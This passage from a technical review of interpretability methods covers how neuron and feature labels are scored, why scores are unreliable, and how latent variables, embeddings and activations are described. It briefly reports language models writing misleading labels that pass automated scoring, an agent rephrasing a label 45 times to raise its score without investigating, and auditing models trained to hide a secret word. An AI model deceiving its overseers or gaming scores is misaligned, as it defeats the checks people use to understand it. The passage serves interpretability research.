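Even a scorer that reads the label carefully can find only the errors that the test passages expose. OpenAI scored each neuron label on ten passages, the five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows how a bad label can get a perfect score on such a test. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". Only a passage containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%.

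The researchers therefore looked directly for errors in the labels of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, all of which had scored at least 0.8. They asked GPT-3.5 to write sentences containing words that fitted each label, and they searched a large collection of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

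These error rates are high for labels that ranked in the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own scoring, although the test was strict in counting any activation above zero, however weak. Within this group, the original score also did not predict which labels would do well (the correlation was −0.1). The narrow range of scores, all between 0.8 and 1, makes this less surprising.

A second experiment tested whether the neurons do what their labels suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers tried such swaps for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, choosing neurons by their labels and scores. On most tasks, these swaps changed the output about as often as swaps of randomly chosen neurons. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations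 tracked the relevant words worked far better, but it still took hundreds of neurons to produce most of the effect. The labels were therefore a poor guide to where the model stored these concepts, and single neurons were probably the wrong unit to study.

Some labels are also too vague to test precisely. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron's label is "mentions of pizza and related food items", the tester has to decide whether the neuron should respond to "mozzarella".

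The formula behind a score can also hide errors. As in the "bank" example, labels that are too broad can score well on coverage alone, and labels that are too narrow can score well on purity alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) presents two checks for this problem. Both start with a correct label and the list of inputs it applies to. One check removes half of those inputs, as if the label were too narrow, and the other adds extra inputs, as if it were too broad. With a sound measure, the score should drop in both cases. Only 5 of the 18 measures tested passed, including ordinary correlation and F1, which combines purity and coverage. AUC failed, as did correlation on a mix of top and random passages, which is the version OpenAI used.

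### How much a score depends on the set-up

If a score measures something about a feature, it should be similar when someone repeats the test with other passages. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this for SAE features in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer and the wording of the label, one at a time. For each, they calculated how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between features:

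$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the set-up changes. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. For Pythia, the results were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
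| The random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A low value for the corpus is partly legitimate, since a feature may behave differently on code and on encyclopedia articles. That reason doesn't apply to a low value for the random draw. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. These differences were not visible in average scores. On Pythia, for example, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora.

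The type of SAE explained less than 7% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, while the draw alone explained 59%. A slightly higher score for a new kind of SAE, measured on one draw from one corpus, is therefore weak evidence that the new kind is better.

Chen's data were much more stable, with an estimated reliability of about 0.9 for Jev's feature rankings when Chen split each set of passages in half. The instability must therefore depend on the details of the test, so it seems sensible to measure it each time. Van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable score overall and advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Fuzzing scores changed a lot when only the wording of the label changed, and Chen's results are a separate reason to distrust them. If researchers can use only one score, detection looks like the better choice, provided that some of the inactive passages resemble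 the active ones.

### Good scores for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the whole pipeline on networks with random weights. They made several randomised versions of each Pythia model from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including one with every weight replaced and one that kept the trained token embeddings. They trained SAEs on the activations, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

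The scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped. As a control, the team replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with random noise, drawn afresh every time the token appeared. Scores then fell to about chance, so the test can detect some differences. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores separate trained from random networks with a single layer.

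This is probably because a random network still processes the same word consistently. Each time "bank" appears, it enters the network as the same vector, and the random layers turn it into something recognisable. An SAE can pick this out as a feature, and an explainer can correctly label it "the word 'bank'". The label deserves its high score, but it doesn't show what the network learned in training, because the pattern was already in the text.

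Heap and colleagues found support for this by measuring how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In the randomised networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range, a difference that the fuzzing score did not reflect. One would expect this wider range if the later features captured more abstract properties.

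Heap and colleagues show that a high average score doesn't establish that an SAE has found anything the model learned, but they explicitly caution against concluding that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. A researcher who wants to claim that an SAE has found something the model learned should run the same test on a randomised copy of the model and report both scores. For a single feature, the score can show that a label predicts when the feature is active, but not that the feature matters.

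### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

A description can score low because the explainer described a clear pattern badly or because the feature has no clear pattern. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to separate these causes by giving each description four scores instead of one.

*Clarity* tests whether someone could use the label to activate the feature. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the test compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random texts. If $a_c$ is the activation on a text that fits the label and $a_n$ the activation on one that doesn't, then

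$$\text{clarity} = \big|\,2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big| .$$

*Responsiveness* applies the same formula to existing texts. A model rates how clearly each text expresses the label's concept, and the test drops the borderline cases.

*Purity* asks whether the feature's strong activations belong to that concept alone. It goes through every possible activation threshold, from high to low, and calculates

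$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of texts above threshold $j$ that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all texts expressing the concept that are above it. This is closer to what Feldhus and Kopf call coverage than to what they call purity.

*Faithfulness* measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept. Let $R_0$ be the share of outputs about the concept with the feature switched off, and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any activation setting tried. The score is $(R_{\max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, or 0 if there is no increase.

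The diagnosis comes from the pattern of scores. The label "the word 'bank'" for the river-bank feature would have low clarity, because many of the texts written to match it would be about loans. It could still have high responsiveness and purity, because the natural texts that activate the feature all contain the word. Puri and colleagues describe similar cases in real features:

| Pattern of scores | Likely problem | Example |
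|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The label is close but imprecise | "Belt", for a feature that responds to having something "under one's belt" |
| Low purity, although the label names the main concept | The feature has several meanings | A feature that responds to its labelled concept and to unrelated ones |
| Lower clarity and purity | The feature also responds to much else | A feature that responds strongly to "each" and to many unrelated words |
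| Low responsiveness and purity | The label is too broad | A general label for a feature with a narrower pattern |

A low purity score may be partly due to the label rather than the feature. A feature with two meanings scores low if the label names only one of them and higher if it names both. Rescoring the same feature with a better label is more informative than the low score alone. When Puri and colleagues replaced Neuronpedia's labels for features of a Gemma SAE with their own, average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. The features hadn't changed, so at least that much of the shortfall must have come from the old labels. The comparison favours the new labels somewhat, because the team had used FADE to refine the prompts that produced them.

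The four scores also reveal problems that simulation misses. Puri and colleagues tested Transluce's labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Using several scores also guards against the weaknesses of each formula. Clarity and responsiveness, for example, are rescaled versions of AUC, which failed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. However, a language model writes the test texts and rates the existing ones, so its mistakes can affect every score.

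### Agreement between models, and its limits

With no answer key for SAE features, one can ask several models and see whether they agree. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a system that combines such agreement with review by people, and tried it on 16,384 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B. Three language models labelled each feature: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The system splits the labels into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates

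$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k \frac{E_k - 1}{N - 1}\, W_k ,$$

where $N$ is the number of explainers, $E_k$ is the number that contributed to group $k$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Each explainer's phrases share a total weight of 1. If two explainers write "the side of a river" and the third writes "financial institutions", the first group contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$ and the second contributes 0, so $S = \tfrac{1}{3}$. If all three agree, $S = 1$.

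Each label also gets three scores: detection, fuzzing, and an embedding score, which measures how close the label's meaning is to that of the activating passages. Experts then review selected features in three stages:

1. They compare similar features to see whether the SAE has split one concept arbitrarily.
2. They decide whether the labels match the activating passages.
3. If the labels don't match, they decide whether the explainers missed a pattern in the wording, missed one in the context, or had no coherent pattern to find.

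A classifier learns from these judgments and extends them to the remaining features.

The first stage can find errors that no score for a single feature would show. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, and only a side-by-side comparison of the features showed that the SAE had divided the words between them arbitrarily.

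Kim and colleagues compared the results with reference judgments that one of them had made for 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged across categories, where 1 is perfect. A rule based only on automatic measures scored 0.36, single experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, and the three experts together scored 0.62. Most of the gain from combining the experts came from replacing the classifier's guesses with direct human judgments, because the 233 features were the ones that at least one expert had reviewed by hand. The more useful finding is that the automatic rule caught only 10% of the features with no coherent pattern and classed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts caught 67 to 87% in their sessions.

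Agreement between models is strong evidence that a description is right only if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of three explainers is wrong about 20% of features. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of features. If their errors have a common cause, all three could be wrong about up to 20% of features, and could also give the same wrong answer. Common causes are likely because language models learn from much the same text, read similar lists of activating passages, and tend to fall back on broad, familiar categories. If all three label the river-bank feature "banks and other financial institutions", then $S = 1$, the same score as if they had all been right.

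Kim and colleagues recognise this problem and added the three scores as a separate check. But this check isn't fully independent either, because Llama 3.1 70B both wrote one of the labels and did the scoring. The inactive test passages were also chosen at random, so they would rarely expose a label that is too broad. The people were open to influence too, and one expert who read the models' shared interpretation before the passages later reversed three judgments. Deliberate deception would be even harder to catch, since researchers have shown that language models can write misleading labels that pass automated scoring.

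### Why careful human labels score badly

If scores tracked quality well, labels based on more careful investigation should score higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this on SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. They first reviewed 50 labels from Delphi by hand and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next word, three were hard to read, and two were false.

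They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could look at weaker activations, write sentences to test its ideas, and turn a feature up to see how the model's output changed. They also asked human interpretability researchers to label features with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and scored all of them. For the 27 features with all three kinds of label, the average scores were:

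| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent only roughly matched the standard pipeline, and the people did much worse. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which scored 59%, was that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". For another feature, the human label was that it anticipates a next word related to applications. That label scored 55%. Delphi's label scored 85.5%, though it described the input and, in Parkhamchuk and Payne's view, missed what the feature does.

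They suggest two explanations. The first is that many features may be too untidy for any short label to score well. This is supported by the fact that all three methods scored lower on features that respond to many different words, but it can't explain why people did worse than Delphi on the same features. They suggest that the scorer is the cause of that gap. Careful labels include exceptions and weaker activations, and the scorer seems to apply such details poorly. The embedding scores fit this explanation, since they don't require a language model to apply the label, and the human labels were less than two points behind on them. People don't always do worse, since Paulo and colleagues had found that human labels scored about as well as Claude's.

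The evidence is limited to 27 features and one fairly small scorer, and the claim that the human labels were better rests on criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne chose and that the experts were writing to meet. Still, the agent's behaviour shows how a system acts when it pursues these scores. It rarely used its tool for testing a feature's effect on the output, because what it learned that way didn't raise the score. It rephrased its label for one feature 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. Scoring the human labels again with a stronger model would help show how much the scorer contributed to their lower scores.

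## Describing latent variables in image generators and dimensions of embeddings

Most of the labels discussed so far start from text that activated a unit. With an image generator, researchers can set a variable to any value and see how the picture changes, which tests what the variable does. A language model still has to describe the change, and it can make some errors with pictures that it wouldn't make with text.

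### Changing one variable at a time

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that list. Training also pushes the numbers towards a standard normal distribution, so that people can draw a new list at random and decode it into a new image. Each number in the list is a *latent variable*. In a basic VAE, training doesn't specify what any of these variables should represent.

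To find out what a latent variable encodes, researchers use *latent traversal*, in which they change that variable in steps, hold the others fixed, and decode each version into an image. In *LatentExplainer*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024) move the variable from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5, which gives five images and covers three standard deviations on either side of the average. They show the images to a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and ask what changes. For one variable of a VAE trained on simple coloured objects, GPT-4o answered that a ball turned from green to red.

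A diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many steps, needs a slightly different procedure. Here $z_i$ is a direction in the model's latent space instead of a single entry, and the altered vector is

$$\tilde{z} = z + \gamma\,\big[\mathcal{G}(z + z_i) - \mathcal{G}(z)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the decoder and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The bracket measures how the decoder's output changes when $z$ moves along $z_i$, and the formula adds a multiple of that change. Zhu and colleagues used five strengths per direction, so the describer again receives a row of five images.

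### Telling the describer how the generator is built

The designers of a generator often know how its latent variables relate to one another, even if they don't know what any of them means. LatentExplainer turns this knowledge into a prompt and handles three kinds of structure.

In a *disentangled* generator, each variable should have the same effect whatever the others are doing. As a formula,

$$p(z_i \mid z_{i'} = \alpha) = p(z_i \mid z_{i'} = \beta) \quad \text{for } i \neq i'.$$

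A language model translates the formula using a small dictionary, in which $p(z_i \mid \cdot)$ becomes "pattern of change", the condition on another variable becomes "other variations", and the equals sign becomes "same". This gives the sentence "These two rows of images show the same pattern of change despite other variations." The system then generates one row by varying only $z_i$, and the other by first changing a different variable and then varying $z_i$ in the same way. Anything that changes in only one row can't be the effect of $z_i$ alone.

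Some generators *combine* their variables into groups. For these, the prompt includes the rule that the pattern should differ when a variable from the same group moves and stay the same when one from another group moves. The images include rows for both cases. In a *conditional* generator, some variables belong to a named property, such as a smile. The prompt gives the property's name and the rule that the row will vary with it if the variable belongs to that property and stay constant otherwise.

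Every prompt ends by asking for the pattern in one sentence, or the words "No clear explanation" if there isn't one.

### Asking several times, and declining to answer

LatentExplainer puts the same prompt to GPT-4o $n$ times, with the randomness of its output turned up enough for the answers to vary. It then calculates how similar the answers are in meaning:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j),$$

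where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between answers $r_i$ and $r_j$. If this certainty score is below 0.2617, the system returns "No clear explanation". Otherwise it returns the answer closest on average to the rest.

Suppose three answers are "the ball gets redder", "the sphere turns red" and "the camera moves closer". The two answers about colour have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and their similarities to the camera answer are 0.2 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The certainty score is $(0.9 + 0.2 + 0.25)/3 = 0.45$, which passes. The method selects the second answer because it has the highest average similarity to the others, 0.575.

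Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold at which the system's decisions to answer best matched human judgments. Three annotators looked at the images, and a variable counted as interpretable if at least two of them saw a clear pattern. They fitted the threshold on all their datasets together and evaluated the system on the same datasets, so its accuracy on a new generator is uncertain.

A high certainty score, like agreement between models, doesn't rule out a shared mistake, since GPT-4o may misread a row of images the same way each time.

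### What the ablation shows

To see how much each part contributes, Zhu and colleagues removed the structural prompt and the uncertainty step in turn. They compared the output with descriptions by the annotators using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared sequences of up to four words. These are the results for GPT-4o on a beta-TCVAE, a VAE whose training penalises dependence between latent variables:

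| Version | CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) | 3DShapes (coloured objects) | dSprites (white flat shapes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 11.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Without the structural prompt | 6.1 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Without the uncertainty step | 22.0 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Full system | 29.9 | 25.4 | 12.6 |

The structural prompt makes the larger difference on all three datasets. The version with only the uncertainty step scored no better than plain GPT-4o. On dSprites, leaving out the uncertainty step raised the BLEU score by 4.6 points, but the other four measures that Zhu and colleagues used were almost the same with and without it, so the gap may mostly reflect wording. The uncertainty step mattered more, however, for a conditional VAE on 3DShapes, where the version without the structural prompt scored 19.3 and the version without the uncertainty step scored 16.7.

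BLEU is a crude measure for this purpose. "The shape shrinks from left to right" and "the white figure gets smaller" describe the same change but share no four-word sequence. Wording may also have inflated the benefit of the structural prompt. The annotators read the same prompts as the model, and both probably repeated phrases from them, such as "pattern of change" and "two rows of images".

The measures based on meaning reduce this problem, but they all compare a description with what people wrote after looking at the same pictures. A high score means that the model describes the pictures much as people do. This is some evidence that the description is faithful, and stronger evidence than a similar score would be for a neuron in a language model, because the pictures show the effect of changing the variable. But neither the model nor the people were shown what changing it does to many other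 starting images. A stronger test would give a second model the description and some new rows, and ask it to pick the row in which that variable changed. On synthetic datasets such as dSprites, one could also measure the shape's size or position directly instead of relying on human descriptions.

### What a describer reads into a picture

A latent variable can change several things at once, and a describer is likely to name whichever is easiest to see. Without the structural prompt, GPT-4o sometimes named a change that occurred in only one of the two rows. Zhu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o could not identify intricate facial features, positions or orientations. This is a serious limitation on dSprites, where the images vary in five ways, three of which are horizontal position, vertical position and orientation. Colour is much easier to identify. For one variable in the face generator,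 the system reported that the faces became lighter in complexion and hair colour, but it could easily have left out any subtler change in face shape.

Describing faces can also involve social judgments. Words such as "younger", "more feminine" or "more professional" interpret skin, hair and clothing, and may reflect a stereotype supplied by the describer. The prompt can encourage this. When Zhu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, the property "young appearance", the descriptions of all three leading directions were about youth. The directions may well have affected apparent age, but the describer received the word before the pictures, and "smoother skin" might have been more accurate for one of them. The generator can also have learned associations from its training photographs, such as one between hair colour and complexion, so it is hard to tell whether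 a bias comes from the generator or the describer. Comparison with human descriptions won't reveal a stereotype that the annotators share. Measuring the images would help, for example by checking whether skin brightness changed while the shape of the face stayed the same.

The describer can also invent a meaning for a variable that has none. Some latent variables barely affect the image, and others change it in ways that no short phrase covers. The answer "No clear explanation" is meant for these cases, but the prompt for disentangled generators states that the rows share a pattern before asking what it is. Without that prompt, GPT-4o tended to give this answer more often. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompt helps the model find the real pattern. Part of the difference could instead arise because the prompt tells the model that a pattern exists. The annotators, whose descriptions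 serve as the standard, were told the same thing. Random directions in BERT produced convincing patterns about as often as real neurons, so a similar control seems necessary here. One could show the system rows from variables known to do nothing, or pair rows from two unrelated variables, and count how often it reports a pattern.

### Asking a language model about an embedding

So far, "embedding" has meant the list of numbers that a language model looks up for one token. It can also mean a single vector that represents a whole item, such as a document, a film or a customer. Search engines and recommender systems use these vectors to find similar items. The vectors can't usually be decoded into a picture, so a describer has to work from the numbers themselves.

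Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*, trained a language model to accept an embedding vector as part of its prompt. A small network called an adapter converts the vector into the format of a token embedding, so a prompt such as "Write a summary of the film" can include the film's vector in place of its title. They trained only the adapter for 20,000 steps and then the whole model for another 300,000, and found that training did not converge without the two stages. Researchers have since used similar designs to question a language model about activations.

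A text encoder produced the film vectors from plot descriptions and reviews. For 24 tasks, such as summarising a film or making it funnier, a larger language model wrote the training answers from the film's title. The describer received the vector but not the title. The answers give the describer fluent examples to learn from, but they can contain facts that the vector doesn't hold, and training then rewards the describer for supplying those facts.

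A second version was trained on clothing reviews, where the training answers can be badly wrong. In one example, the customer's reviews praise a soft hat that fits a large head. The training answer, a profile that the larger model wrote from these reviews, adds that the customer is a woman, gives a shoe size, and says that the shoes look great, although no shoes appear in the reviews.

Tennenholtz and colleagues check a description by running it through the text encoder and measuring the cosine similarity between the result and the original vector, which they call *semantic consistency*. They can calculate it for any point in the space, including points where no film exists, but a text can evidently score high and still be wrong about the films. Summaries scored 0.91, and 100 human raters gave them 0.87 out of 1 for consistency with the plot. When the task was to list similarities between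 two films, semantic consistency was still 0.86, but the raters' score fell to 0.37.

The tests on invented films are the most distinctive part of the work. To make one, the researchers mix the vectors of two real films:

$$w = (1 - \alpha)\,w_A + \alpha\,w_B .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and *Forrest Gump* as one of the films, the trained model's descriptions were clearly more consistent with the mixed vector than those of GPT-4 and another text-only model, which had to describe the mixture from text alone. No title or plot exists for the midpoint, so the trained model must be using some information from the vector. Consistency declined for mixtures further from both real films, and it generally declined when the researchers moved a film's vector along a direction such as "funny", beyond where real films lie.

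The results differed for user vectors. The researchers tested whether a written profile could predict which films the user would like, and the predictions improved as they pushed the user's tastes to an extreme. They suspect this is because someone who likes almost nothing but comedies is easier to predict. If so, the improvement is weak evidence that the descriptions became more accurate. Invented points in general have no true description to compare with, so researchers can only check whether one vector or prediction is consistent with another.

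### Labels for the features of text embeddings

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split text embeddings into features and then label each feature, as they do with activations. An early example, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), did this for the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. One language model wrote the labels and another tested them. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compared methods for identifying what language models prefer when they grade other models' answers, and found that SAE-based methods gave substantially more interpretable features than the alternatives.

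In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use feature labels to suggest what drives an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. They select features that predict the outcome and show GPT-4o ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly. GPT-4o writes three candidate labels. A smaller model applies each label to 200 texts, and the system keeps the one that best separates strong from weak activations. On held-out data from three datasets, 45 of 60 labels significantly predicted the outcome, compared with 24 for the best alternative method.

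They also prove how much predictive power a label can lose. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't, and let $S(\hat{Z})$ be the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the label. Then

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{purity}, \text{coverage})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0])} ,$$

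with purity and coverage in Feldhus and Kopf's sense. Suppose a feature and its label each apply to 10% of headlines, and the feature goes with a difference of 0.15 in clicks. With purity and coverage of 90%, the label is guaranteed a difference of only about $0.15 - 0.11 = 0.04$. At 80%, the guarantee disappears. The significant headline labels had differences between 0.09 and 0.26, so for labels of ordinary quality the held-out test is much better evidence than the theorem. That test concerns clicks, however. A label can predict clicks well and still be a poor account of the feature, and only the comparison with activations addresses that.

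*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to pairs of chatbot answers that people have chosen between. The researchers train an SAE with 32 features on the *difference* between the embeddings of the two answers, so a feature might be "uses emojis" or "refuses the request". GPT-5 labels each feature from five pairs. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and picks the answer in each that better fits the label. The researchers keep the label if these choices correlate significantly with the feature.

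This is a real test on new data, but it is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which explains roughly 3% of the variance. The researchers call the labels a starting point and recommend reading examples across the range of a feature's values. In one dataset, for example, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The label alone suggests that people disliked environmental advice, but the examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions.

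They also compared the labels with reasons people had written for their choices. At least one of the four active features matched the stated reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features, so many of the matches probably come from labels or reasons broad enough to fit almost anything.

Without such checks, labels can miss what distinguishes a feature. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) compared a model's helpful practice answers to maths problems with its harmful ones, as judged by their estimated effect on training. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the answers, and GPT-5 labelled each feature from the 15 answers that activated it most. GPT-5 saw no answers in which the feature was inactive, and the procedure doesn't include testing the labels on other answers. One feature common among helpful answers was labelled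 as step-by-step work that ends with a number on a separate line in a fixed format. The instructions required that format in every answer, so this part of the label may not distinguish the answers that activate the feature from those that don't.

Several features common among harmful answers had labels about faulty arithmetic, such as taking a percentage of the wrong quantity. Those labels fit the researchers' other findings, but GPT-5 can detect a wrong calculation by reading it, whether or not the embedding encodes the mistake. Also showing GPT-5 answers that don't activate the feature would help with both problems. If those answers had the same format or the same errors, GPT-5 would have to base the label on something else. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this, giving the explainer ten documents that activate a feature and ten that don't.

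## Feeding an activation into a language model and questioning it

Unlike an explainer, which works from text that activates a unit, a verbalizer takes the activation itself as input. The film describer of Tennenholtz and colleagues similarly took a film's vector as input. Most verbalizers for language models start as copies of the target model, so an activation already has the right number of dimensions to go into them.

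### Putting a vector where a word goes

The layers of a language model process any vector they receive, whether or not it came from the token embedding table. Researchers can therefore write a prompt containing a placeholder, such as "?", and overwrite the placeholder's vector with an activation from another run. Attention in later layers then carries information from that position to the words that follow, as it would for an ordinary token. For example, one could take the activation on "bank" in the canoe sentence, put it in place of the question mark in "In simpler words, ? means", and see how the model continues.

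Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) and SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) do this without any training. They insert the activation either as a token embedding or at an intermediate layer.

The weakness of this approach is that an activation from the middle of the network is unlike anything the model normally receives near its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this a built-in problem of methods like Patchscopes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave such activations to an untrained copy of the target, it wrote nonsense. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that untrained models scored close to chance on seven yes-or-no classification tasks, although they suspect the prompt format was part of the cause.

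### Training on questions with known answers

To train a verbalizer, researchers need activations paired with correct descriptions, and nobody knows what the correct descriptions are. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, got around this by planting the answer in the input:

1. They put an instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate, in front of an ordinary user message.
2. They ran the target model on both and recorded its activations.
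3. They had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction.
4. They inserted the activations into a copy of the target and fine-tuned the copy to give those answers.

Some training examples include only activations from the user's message, and none from the instruction that precedes it. The verbalizer then has to detect the instruction's effect on those later activations.

One training example shows both the strength and the weakness of the data. The assistant was instructed to give a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, and the user then asked if there was a thought-provoking idea to discuss. The training question was how the assistant engages the user, and the answer was that it presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". The mention of paradoxes is specific and follows from the instruction, but the quoted phrase would fit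 almost any lively conversation. A verbalizer trained on such answers will probably learn to pad its own.

A more serious problem is that the activation may not encode the answer, even though the answer is true of the instruction. If it doesn't, the verbalizer can only improve in training by guessing. The film describer's training answers had the same problem.

### Activation oracles

LatentQA used one kind of training data. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a verbalizer that could answer any question about an activation, which they call an *activation oracle*, and trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

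| Training data | Examples | What the oracle has to do | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no to questions such as "Is this statement true?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens that came just before or after the activations | The text itself |

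The third kind needs no labels, so any text can supply more of it. The oracle never has to predict the tokens that supplied the activations, so it can't succeed by decoding those same words. Most classification examples supply only one activation because, given activations from a whole sequence, the oracle could often recover the text and classify that instead, a shortcut known as *text inversion*.

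The prompt gives the layer, then one placeholder per activation, then the question: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The activations go in after the oracle's second layer, according to the formula

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|} ,$$

where $h_i$ is the vector that the oracle already holds at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the activation from the target. The formula rescales the activation to the length of $h_i$ and adds it. In two dimensions, if $h_i = (3, 4)$, its length is 5. An activation of $(0, 10)$ becomes $(0, 5)$, and the sum is $(3, 9)$. An activation of $(0, 100)$ gives exactly the same sum. The oracle therefore receives the activation's direction but not its size. This lets it accept vectors from different layers, or differences between two activations, without further adjustment, but it loses anything that the target encodes in the size.

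LatentQA replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing the vector after the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training. They chose the second layer over the first because it improved results by 1 to 11% on Llama 3.3 70B, although the choice may not matter for smaller models.

The training activations come from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model's layers, and the main tests use the halfway point. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, training took 10 hours on a single GPU.

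More varied training data helped. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when trained on all three kinds of data. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples and used context prediction for 60% of them. Most scores rose, even though the oracle saw fewer questions and answers. Oracles trained on all three kinds of data matched or beat the best alternative on three of four auditing tasks, which mostly tested whether they could recover knowledge trained into a model.

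The oracle got some help from the questions in those tests. For each secret-keeping task, the researchers wrote two questions and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. One of the questions about a model trained to hide a word was "What is the secret word in this text?" An auditor who didn't know there was a secret word would have had no reason to ask this. For another task, the researchers used a single open question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", which is closer to how an audit would begin.

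### Answering from a short list of concepts

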